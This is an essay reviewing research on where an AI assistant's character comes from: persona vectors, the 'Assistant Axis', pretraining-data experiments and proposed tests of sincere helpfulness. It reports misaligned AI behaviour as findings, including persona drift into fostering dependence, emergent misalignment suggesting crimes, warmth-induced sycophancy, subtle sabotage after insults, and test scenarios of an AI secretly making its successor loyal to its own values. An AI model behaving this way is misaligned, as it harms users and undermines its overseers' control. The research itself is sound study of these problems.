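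The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers, consultants, analysts and tutors were towards the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from the professional end. On the rest of the top ten directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 (exactly halfway) from the nearer end.

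In Qwen, one of those other directions looks relevant to care. It has caregivers, counsellors and healers at one end, and hackers, spies, saboteurs and robots at the other, with the Assistant somewhere in between. Since the second end includes robots, the Assistant's position doesn't imply that it is partly malicious. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe the direction as running from empathetic to blunt, so it may mostly reflect tone.

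They also repeated the procedure with 240 traits and measured which roles and traits were most similar to the default Assistant overall.

| Model | Closest roles | Closest traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
| Qwen | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
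| Llama | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

To measure how Assistant-like a model is at any moment, Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis":

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default Assistant − average of the fully played roles

This direction is close to the most important one from the role analysis. At the middle layer, their cosine similarity was above 0.71 in every model (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The direction also affects behaviour. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen said it was Qwen. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

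### The same direction before post-training

Lu and colleagues looked for the axis in base models in two ways. In one test, they fed the base version of Gemma answers that the post-trained version had written. The role vectors from the two versions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99, and the most important directions had a similarity of 0.93. The base model can therefore represent the same differences between characters. But because it didn't write the answers, this test can't show which characters it would produce on its own.

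In the other, more informative test, the researchers took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They added it to the activations of the base versions while these completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Pushing towards the Assistant end made supportive and professional roles more common and religious ones less common. The roles included therapists, consultants and coaches, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

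Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters already in the base models, and that it acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. The steering results support this conclusion. They also support a premise the optimistic argument needs, that the Assistant draws on human helpers.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and they still changed the fully post-trained model's behaviour. The results suggest that a model learns to represent flatterers early, but the study did not test when it learns to represent caring people.

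The Assistant also differs between languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the English analysis in Qwen with 30 roles and 50 questions, and their axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the original. They then extracted an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and was generally higher for languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large share. The overall trend is expected if web text shapes the Assistant, but developers probably also use less post-training data in rarer languages, and Yoo and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes.

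### Professionals and volunteers

Evaluators and consultants, two of the roles closest to the Assistant, are usually paid, unlike the man who explained the valve. This seems to favour the guess that the Assistant's character comes from people who help for a living, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because most short names for people who help are job titles. English has no common word for someone who answers strangers' questions about boilers. He might count as an amateur, a reviewer or a generalist, which are also close roles, and some of the others, such as moderator and tutor, are often unpaid.

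The base-model test had a similar bias. "My job is to" invites an occupation, and Lu and colleagues' categories for the completions included mental health, coaching and professional services but not volunteering. People also tend to describe their jobs this way on pages meant to attract clients. A therapist's website might say that her job is to help people feel heard, while a woman in a support group would just ask a man how he slept, without describing her role. The axis could be promoting the voice of the website, which would be less reassuring because its kind words are partly meant to attract clients.

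The trait results are more encouraging. Generosity was among the traits closest to the Assistant in both Qwen and Llama, and Llama's Assistant was also patient and supportive. These traits would suit both the best forum volunteers and a good therapist. Gemma's Assistant was calm and methodical, which would fit a careful volunteer or an auditor equally well.

The list of roles also affects the result because principal component analysis favours differences that divide many of the characters. A feature scored 1 if present and 0 if absent has a variance of 0.25 if half the roles have it, but only about 0.07 if 20 of 275 do. A list with many fantastical characters will therefore tend to produce a direction that separates them from sober ones, even if the model also represents the difference between paid and unpaid helpers.

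*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of roles can matter. It used 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The most important direction ran from individuals to large institutions, and the default Assistant was in the middle or somewhat towards the institutions. The contrast between individuals and institutions had a cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis of only 0.23 in one model and 0.35 in the other. The Assistant's extreme position in the original study is thus relative to the characters used there. A list of only plumbers, nurses, help desk workers and forum regulars would be a better test of where its helpfulness comes from.

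An assistant also keeps much of its own character when prompted to play a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had a small Gemma model play an English teacher, a janitor, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy, and separately had it write stories. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in each case. The played characters kept many of the Assistant's features, but characters in the stories had almost none. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every played character, including the dog.

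Lu and colleagues' "consultant" is therefore probably in part the Assistant playing a consultant. They noticed that models told to be a researcher or a lawyer, two of the roles nearest the Assistant, usually still called themselves AIs. Some roles may be close to the Assistant simply because it can play them without changing much. Danilov and colleagues found that the teacher was closest to the Assistant in style, which at least agrees with the original study, where tutors and teachers were also close. However, a role vector measures how a model plays a stereotype, and most forum posts are by people who don't fit one.

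### When users talk about their feelings

Lu and colleagues also tracked the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another model played the user. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They moved away from it when users described emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. The user's latest message predicted much of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. Technical questions, requests for how-to advice and well-defined tasks kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional messages, such as one from a user whose hands had shaken in a pottery class, tended to move them away from it.

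The Assistant therefore seems closer to someone who answers questions about spreadsheets than to someone who posts in a support group. This weakens the case that the Assistant learned to care from support groups. It also seems to conflict with the base-model result, in which the same axis promoted therapists. One possible explanation is that the Assistant typically shows a therapist's professional reserve but doesn't typically talk intimately with distressed users.

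The models' behaviour after drifting suggests that they weren't moving towards the better members of support groups. In one conversation, Qwen told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever", and did not encourage them to see other people. It behaved more like a helper who wants to be needed, or a devoted companion in a romance novel, than like the woman in the sleep thread, who was delighted when the man went to stay with his brother.

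Lu and colleagues then replayed the conversation with "activation capping", which raises the model's position on the axis whenever it falls below a typical value for the Assistant. The model still offered emotional support but gently suggested contact with other people. In separate tests with prompts designed to make models play harmful characters, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. So models behave more safely near the Assistant end of the axis, at least in these models, but this could come from trained caution as well as from concern for the user.

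Models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance does not measure malice, because angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demons gave more harmful answers.

Later work supports the finding about emotions but qualifies the one about coding. Danilov and colleagues identified a feature that is normally active when a model speaks as an immersed character. It appeared in only 4.3% of ordinary Assistant conversations, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer models in long sessions as coding agents. Some drifted substantially, and a few drifted almost immediately, so practical work doesn't always keep a model close to the Assistant.

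### What activations can show about motive

Even a perfect match between the Assistant and a human role would be little evidence of why the Assistant helps. The role vector for a tutor would average over devoted tutors and bored ones, unless the prompts specify a motive or the questions describe situations where kindness requires a sacrifice.

Playing a character can also change what a model says without changing much else. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play various historical people, and it always identified itself as the assigned person. They then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones by a model's activations, and found that prompting hardly changed what the model represented as true. Even after training on a character's answers, false statements that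 the character would have believed moved only 5% of the way from the typical false statement to the typical true one. A model could similarly talk like a devoted nurse without representing the patient's recovery as something to pursue. This is only an analogy, since the probes tested factual beliefs rather than motives.

Philosophers disagree about what would count as a motive in a language model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) contrast two views of mental states. On one, a system has a desire if attributing that desire predicts its behaviour well enough. The other also requires an internal representation that functions as a desire. On either view, a direction that makes replies sound generous isn't enough by itself. Researchers would have to show that it predicts or changes what the model does when generosity requires giving something up.

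A model's activations could still distinguish sincere helpers from insincere ones when their words are identical. Qin and colleagues gave models different role prompts followed by exactly the same text, and the activations still ranked the roles from individual to institutional almost as well as before. Researchers could do the same with prompts describing two men who give identical advice about a valve, one who wants the boiler to work and one who is waiting to sell a new boiler. The difference between the model's activations in the two cases would give a direction for sincerity, and researchers could see where the default Assistant lies on it.

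The Assistant's position along the direction would show only which kind of man it resembles while it gives advice. It would be more important to test whether pushing the model along the direction changes its recommendation when it is offered a reward for recommending the new boiler. If the push does change it, the direction would be related to motive and not just to how the model represents a description of a salesman.

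## What happens when the training text is changed

A model's activations can show which characters the Assistant resembles, but not whether any particular text caused the resemblance. To find that out, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model changes. They have done this with volunteers' answers, documents about AIs, documents about compassion, bad advice and friendlier replies.

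### Training on volunteers' answers

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) used helper text to train preference models, which score the quality of a text. Developers use these scores as rewards in post-training, but the human judgments that preference models learn from are expensive. Askell and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage, preference-model pretraining, in which a model learns from judgments that web users have already made.

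They took 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by votes, with an extra point for an answer the asker had accepted. They added 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, also ranked by votes, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. For each pair,

loss = log(1 + e^(score of worse text − score of better text))

The loss is about 0.69 when the two texts score equally and 0.05 when the better text scores three points higher, so training raises the better text's score relative to the other's. The researchers then trained the models on small sets of other judgments, such as which summary is better or whether an action is morally acceptable. With only 500 training pairs, models of more than about a billion parameters did significantly better if they had been through the extra stage.

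These labels record whether people liked an answer, so a salesman who explains the valve perfectly gets the same votes as a sincere helper. The Wikipedia pairs come closest to reflecting motives, since a vandal means to spoil the page, but they don't distinguish an editor who cares about readers from one who just hates errors.

For a separate experiment, Askell and colleagues trained early research models to always behave as if they had just read a long prompt showing a helpful assistant. Half of the text they used came from Stack Exchange, and they labelled the volunteers' answers as the Assistant's.

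Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) scaled up the method in *WorldPM*, training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They had first compared sites by training a smaller model on 800,000 pairs from each. Stack Exchange gave a score of 84.4 on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3. Answering mathematics questions seldom involves comforting anyone, so the model probably learned more about good answers than about kind people. As the training data grew, the models got steadily better at spotting well-written answers that were wrong or irrelevant, but not at predicting people's more subjective preferences.

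In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write such answers itself. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of these, 400 were Stack Exchange answers, 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 were stories from Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Because wikiHow articles are long, they and the Stack Exchange answers supplied about 84% of the text in the training replies.

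The resulting model was surprisingly good for its time. In a test on 300 prompts, people rated its replies 43% of the time as equal to or better than GPT-4's. Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use. This is close to the optimist's premise that post-training selects from characters the model already has.

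The study is poor evidence about those characters' motives, however. The researchers wanted replies that sounded like an assistant, so they removed every Stack Exchange answer that used "I" or "my". They would have removed a volunteer's answer that said "my own did this last winter, so send me a photo if you get stuck", but kept the same instructions in an impersonal style. They also left out most of Reddit, where they thought people voted for wit over help. Their results show that volunteers' answers can teach a model to be helpful, but a model could learn the same thing from answers people wrote for money.

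Post-training datasets have also grown well beyond a thousand hand-picked examples. Olmo 3's developers released an open mixture of 2.15 million conversations, which other researchers now reuse.

### Adding documents about AIs

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can affect an Assistant's choices comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, for which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models were meant to differ only in their training text about AIs. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

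The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions for an AI assistant in 4,174 situations. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The added documents covered 2,671 of these situations, and the researchers kept the other 1,503 as a separate test. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

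| Text about AIs | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary amount | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The effect lasted through post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

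This supports the general idea that an Assistant inherits its character from pretraining. It gives less support to the version that depends on how many good characters a corpus contains. Removing AI text affected more than 9% of the pretraining documents but reduced misaligned choices less than adding 1% of new documents did. Adding bad AI characters had little effect, and after post-training that model made better choices than the ordinary one. Counting good and bad characters would not have predicted either result.

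Timing mattered too. When Tice and colleagues added documents throughout training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% when they added documents only in a short stage at the end. The short stage used about a tenth as many documents, so forum threads spread thinly over trillions of tokens might have less influence than their total size suggests.

The added documents also often described an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the good one. Most helpful posts don't do this. Someone who explains a boiler valve, for example, almost never mentions that he thought about selling a new boiler and decided against it. So the experiment tests training on text that makes an AI's reasons clear, while the optimistic argument relies on a model inferring the reasons of the people who write helpful posts.

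The model also gives up nothing by choosing an answer on a test. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too small for long, realistic tasks and that their post-training didn't include the kind of reinforcement learning now common. They also acknowledge that they couldn't afford to repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance.

### Adding documents about compassion

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to make a model more compassionate toward animals. They chose this trait partly because developers seldom train for it, which makes the effect of new text easier to see. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been through post-training, and trained one copy on about 2,500 machine-written documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

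The test has 26 questions about farming, research, city planning and other situations that affect animals. A model grades each reply on points such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful alternatives. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated training, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which are too close to distinguish.

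The original comparison was uneven, because the documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. But the advantage was later lost, whatever caused it. That loss seems to conflict with the lasting effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents after post-training and Tice and colleagues added theirs before. If so, character that a model acquires from its original corpus could last longer than this result implies.

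Training on documents that linked compassion to AI assistants had a larger effect than training on documents that only linked it to good decisions. This suggests that a model can learn about kindness without learning that the Assistant is kind. A model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference persisted after further training. The animal documents never mentioned human welfare, so the model seems to have learned something broader than a list of rules about animals.

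The model may not have learned to care, though. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately wrote about compassionate policies that led to more efficiency and innovation, rather than giving moral instructions. A model could learn from this that good institutions consider animals because doing so brings practical benefits. A helper who only performs care could have the same reason, and a test in which the model gives up nothing by being compassionate can't distinguish that reason from a sincere one.

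### When the help is harmful

Bad help gives much more evidence about motive than good help does. For example, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models turned malicious after training on insecure code written for 6,000 programming requests, an effect now called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused this effect.

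Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing with ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 6,000 examples of one kind. All the copies trained on incorrect advice became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the suggestions from a copy trained only on incorrect advice about cars included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

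These OpenAI researchers also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder and found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for playing things down. The models seem to have inferred different kinds of character from different kinds of bad help, much as a reader would.

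An invented example shows why this works much better with harmful answers. Suppose a malicious helper gives harmful advice half the time, while sincere and performed helpers each give it once in a hundred answers. One harmful answer multiplies the odds that the helper is malicious rather than sincere by 50, while one good answer only roughly halves them. Neither answer changes the odds that the helper is sincere rather than performed, because those two give good advice equally often.

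This fits another OpenAI result, in which about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment. Enough good help is strong evidence against a saboteur, but no evidence against a salesman who has nothing to gain from sabotage. So emergent misalignment supports the optimist's claim that models infer a character from how it helps, but only when the choice is between decent and malicious characters.

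Later training can also override a prior learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AIs didn't protect it from emergent misalignment.

Most of this evidence comes from machine-written answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked whether human text can have the same effect. They first fine-tuned four open models, of 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice. Features for manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while those for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language became less active. This suggests the models link the quality of advice with something like concern for the person receiving it.

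The researchers then searched a million web pages from a collection used to train Olmo 3 and ranked them by how strongly they activated the features that cause misalignment. Many of the top pages were opinion blogs or descriptions of fictional villains. The researchers tidied up 1,000 of these pages and put a suitable request before each, so that the pages served as replies. Training on these replies produced very few malicious answers, and the highest rate, 4.6%, came from a model whose answers were incoherent a third of the time. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new requests and replies inspired by the same pages, training on them produced up to 10.4% malicious answers in a model that stayed mostly coherent. When the same model was trained on replies inspired by random pages, 4.0% of its answers were malicious.

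Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that pretraining creates the character and machine-written dialogues attach it to the Assistant's role. By analogy, forum threads could teach a model what kind people are like without making the Assistant kind. But a forum answer already responds to someone, unlike a blog post about a villain with an invented request placed above it. The LIMA results show that such human answers can change an Assistant's behavior, at least its helpfulness.

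### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that training models to be warmer made them less reliable. They had GPT-4o add more empathy and validation to 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations while keeping the factual content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the results, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. If models associated warmth with genuine care, this training might have made them more reliable, since someone who cares about a worried patient has a reason to get the facts right.

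On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the researchers' example, a user who is feeling low says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees with him.

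Except for the smallest, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. They also still refused harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these versions were about as accurate as the originals, sometimes more so. This suggests that fine-tuning itself didn't cause the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than warmth.

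Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often have to choose between warmth and honesty, so human text may link friendly language with avoiding disagreement. If they are right, training a model to sound warm also teaches it to imitate people who tell others what they want to hear. Some of these people care a great deal, as a devoted friend may when telling a white lie to someone who is struggling, while others want to be liked. Either way, the user gets the wrong medical answer, so developers can't assume that training a model to sound caring will also make it reliable.

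Warmth and accuracy can go together. The woman in the sleep thread was both kind and sensible, and the researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Their experiment changed the tone of answers to many kinds of question, but it gave the model no examples of people making an unwelcome correction out of concern for someone. Support groups contain some such examples, but a developer who chose posts only for their warmth could easily leave them out.

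### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed the amount of helper text in pretraining and then tested whether the Assistant still helped when helping was costly or unobserved. Vetter and colleagues describe adding or removing documents during pretraining as the direct test of their own account, and say it was beyond their budget. For the helper genres, the design of *Alignment Pretraining* could be adapted by training five models that differ only in this text:

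- an ordinary model, for comparison;
- a model without the helper exchanges, trained on other text about the same topics instead;
- a model with twice as many helper exchanges;
- a model that gets the same information as encyclopedia entries, without anyone helping anyone;
- a model that gets answers by paid support staff in place of the volunteers' answers, matched for length, subject and accuracy.

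Finding the exchanges in which people help each other would be harder than removing one labelled format, since they also occur in blog comments and general discussion. But there is enough of this text for a serious test. Question-and-answer forums alone make up 2.6% of text that passes the DCLM filter, or 13 billion tokens in a training run of 500 billion. Tice and colleagues added only 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining, although those documents were written for the experiment.

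Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training. Five models would take 100,000 hours, and training each three times to measure chance variation would take 300,000. A developer could use about 90% less computing by changing only the midtraining stage. This would work for testing the effect of doubling the helper text, but not of removing it, because pretraining would already have included it.

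All five models would then need the same post-training. It should consist mainly of replies that both sincere helpers and people only acting helpful would write, since examples of kindness that requires sacrifice would directly teach the behavior being tested. The researchers should also test the models before post-training, by having them continue dialogues, to see whether post-training erased a difference between them.

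Helping doesn't use up a language model's free time, so the tests need to give it some other reason not to help. A prompt could tell the Assistant that its operator ranks it by sales, then have a user describe a boiler that needs only a new washer rather than replacing. Another could tell the Assistant that it is rewarded for the number of conversations it finishes, then have a confused user come back for the fifth time. To test unobserved help, researchers could tell the model that nobody will record or grade part of a task, then compare the quality of that part with the rest. They would also have to check whether the model believed them.

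Removing tutorials and forums would probably make a model worse at answering questions, which could look like a loss of care. The tests should therefore include versions with no conflict or cost, and compare

drop = good help without a cost − good help with a cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary model helps well in 90% of cases when helping doesn't require giving something up and in 60% when it does, a drop of 30 points. If a model trained without the helper exchanges scored 80% and 50%, the same 30-point drop, it would be less able to help but no less willing to give something up. If it scored 80% and 35%, the drop would be 45 points, and removing the exchanges would probably have affected its character.

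If the drop grew when researchers removed helper exchanges and shrank when they doubled them, that would be strong evidence for the quantity version of the optimistic argument. If removing them made a difference but doubling them didn't, a modest number of examples would seem to be enough, which fits the resemblance version better. If paid staff's answers worked as well as volunteers', the effect would come from the form of the exchange rather than the writers' motives. The encyclopedia version of the text would show whether the effect depended on examples of people helping each other or only on the information they gave.

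Doubling the helper text could also make the drop larger. This would suggest that the model had learned to help for thanks and votes, and so helped less without them.

If no version differed from the ordinary model, the Assistant's willingness to help even when helping puts it at a disadvantage would seem to come from other human writing or from post-training. But only a large enough experiment could support that conclusion. With 1,000 independent test situations and success rates near 60%, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between two models, even without variation between training runs, so a real effect of two or three points could go unnoticed. A model of this size might also be too weak to show how a more capable one would behave when it had something to gain by not helping.

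## How far the optimistic prior depends on these genres

Until someone runs that experiment, a calculation can show how much the optimistic argument depends on the helper genres. It assumes that a model starts post-training as if it had picked a helpful-seeming character at random from its corpus, and estimates how likely that character is to be sincere.

### Two groups of text

For each group of pages, let the share be its fraction of the corpus's tokens. Let the rate be the fraction of its text that shows a helpful-seeming character, and let sincerity be the fraction of those characters who are sincere, counted by the amount of text. Then

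prior = Σ (share × rate × sincerity) / Σ (share × rate)

where Σ means adding up over the groups. The simplest version has two groups, the helper genres and everything else. Their shares come from the count by Wettig and colleagues. The other four inputs are guesses.

| Group | Share | Rate | Share × rate | Sincerity | All three multiplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helper genres | 16.3% | 40% | 6.52% | 70% | 4.56% |
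| Everything else | 83.7% | 9% | 7.53% | 35% | 2.64% |
| **Total** | | | **14.05%** | | **7.20%** |

The prior is 7.20 / 14.05, or about 0.51.

The 40% is at least plausible. If it is right, helpful-seeming characters in the helper genres fill 6.5% of the corpus, which is between the earlier estimates for visible exchanges (2.9%) and for all helpful text in these formats (10.1%). The studies of volunteers' motives are compatible with 70% sincerity but don't establish it. The 35% is the weakest guess, because it covers sales pages, thoughtful bloggers and kind characters in novels alike.

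On these figures, the helper genres make up 16.3% of the tokens but supply 46% of the helpful-seeming text. If w is the 46% share, the formula simplifies to 0.35 + 0.35w, so the prior cannot exceed 0.70 even if a developer trains only on helper text. In the next table, one input changes at a time.

| Change | Prior |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.51 |
| Remove the helper genres | 0.35 |
| Raise their share to 27% | 0.57 |
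| Cut their sincerity to 50% | 0.42 |
| Raise sincerity everywhere else to 50% | 0.59 |
| Double the rate everywhere else to 18% | 0.46 |
| Give the helper genres ten times the weight | 0.66 |

The helper genres add 0.16 to the prior. Without them, the character would probably be performing, rather than being about as likely to be sincere as not. The prior is slightly more sensitive to sincerity in the rest of the corpus than in the helper genres, because the rest supplies a little over half of the helpful-seeming text.

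Helper genres make up roughly 27% of the text that remains after either of the quality filters studied by Wettig and colleagues, but the two filters would affect the prior differently. If the neutral knowledge articles that FineWeb-Edu favours show no character, the prior under that filter is only about 0.52. The DCLM filter removes most commercial pages, which probably makes the remaining text more sincere. Raising the helper genres' share to 27% and sincerity in other genres to 50% gives a prior of 0.62.

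### How much resemblance could matter

The tenfold weight in the last row represents the resemblance version of the optimistic argument, in which a character counts for more if it writes like an assistant. The helper genres then account for 90% of the effective weight. Raising their share to 27% lifts the prior only from 0.66 to 0.68, while cutting their sincerity to 50% lowers it to 0.48. If resemblance decides which character a model picks, the prior depends almost entirely on the motives of the people who write most like an assistant.

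A factor of ten is probably too high. The DCLM filter, a crude measure of resemblance, multiplies the share of question-and-answer forums by 3.2, but it increases the four helper formats as a whole, relative to other text, by a factor of only 1.9.

*Story Imprinting* tested resemblance more directly. The researchers trained a model on 8,000 short stories, half about a helpful, polite adviser and half about a contrasting character. When told not to do something, one kind of character started talking about bees and the other about crows, and the researchers swapped the animals in a second run. When the contrasting character was dismissive, the Assistant later showed the adviser's habit in ordinary chats about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. When the contrasting character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the figures were about 30% and 20%.

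In another version, both characters were advisers and the stories differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The Assistant adopted the habit of advisers from places like Yale 49.6% of the time, and the habit of advisers from places like Wichita State 21.7% of the time.

If these ratios worked as weights in the formula, the prior would be 0.63 for the first comparison, 0.55 for the second and 0.58 for the third. The first ratio is the least relevant because a dismissive character doesn't seem helpful, so the calculation already excludes it. A weight of about 2 therefore seems more realistic than 10, although nobody knows whether ratios from a few thousand stories hold across trillions of tokens.

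The university result is a little worrying for anyone who hopes that the Assistant takes after the kindest helpers. Developers presumably never meant to give it an elite education, and a degree from Yale doesn't show whether someone cares. The researchers suggest that the Assistant may resemble people with such degrees because it is an expert on many technical subjects. If so, a consultant could be a closer match than the retired machinist who is fond of his students.

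Other characters may be closer to the Assistant than any volunteer. The Assistant is an AI, and its internal activity most resembles that of professionals such as evaluators and consultants. If professionals and AIs had 90% of the effective weight and forum volunteers 5%, cutting the volunteers' sincerity from 70% to 50% would lower the prior by one percentage point. The evidence on AI characters is mixed. In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people, so being an AI may matter less than how a character behaves.

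### Whether frequency sets a character's weight

The formula assumes that twice as much text about a character gives it twice the weight. One reader of Marks and colleagues objected that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that weighted characters by frequency should stay harmless after training on such code. Marks and colleagues replied that the code looked deliberately bad, and that only the increase in broadly malicious replies over the original model counts, since such replies remain rare even after the training.

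Both can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. If 1 in 1,000 programmers is malicious, but 1 in 50 of those who write this kind of code is, then training on the code makes a malicious character 20 times as likely and still leaves 98% of the probability on harmless characters. The result is therefore compatible with frequency setting the starting point, but doesn't prove it.

Another reader suggested separating how common a character is from how close it is, meaning how little training has to change the model to reach it. The reader also proposed an experiment in which researchers would write documents about two invented assistants, John, who likes the beach and football, and Sam, who likes the beach and basketball. They would then train the model to like the beach and see how many more documents about John it takes before the model reliably likes football too.

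The same design would work for helpers. The documents could describe two advisers, one who returns to old threads and one who is waiting to sell something, in ratios from 1:1 to 1:100. Researchers would then train the Assistant only on answers that both advisers would give, and see whose other habits it picked up. If frequency determines each adviser's weight in the prior, the habits should appear in roughly the same ratios as the documents.

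*Alignment Pretraining* already suggested that the relationship isn't proportional. *Story Imprinting* also found that rare behaviour can have a large effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a friendly adviser who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The Assistant then did the same in 16% of conversations with rude users, and never with polite ones. With a second model and a fixed set of questions, 100 such stories produced harmful advice 3.2% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the question, and 2,000 produced it 12.8% to 53.1% of the time. Twenty times as many stories raised the low end of the range only about fourfold and the high end about two-and-a-half-fold.

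The 16% may have a simpler explanation, though. Only 1.7% of all the stories showed sabotage, but every story in which someone insulted the adviser did, so a model that went by frequency in that situation would have predicted sabotage every time. If this explanation is right, the sum in the formula should cover only text about situations like the one the Assistant is in. That would be millions of pages for ordinary boiler advice, but perhaps only a few thousand for a choice between a customer's interests and an employer's sales target. In the second case, the honesty of those pages' writers would matter far more than the average for the corpus.

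Text that reveals a motive may also influence a model more than text that hides it. In another of these experiments, advisers in 4,000 stories gave good advice about spreadsheets and good emotional support, and only the narrator's descriptions of their body language suggested which they preferred. The Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 66% of the time after training on advisers who seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after training on neutral narration, and 16% after training on advisers who seemed to dislike them. This fits the idea that novels, which have narrators, can teach a model more about motives than forum threads can.

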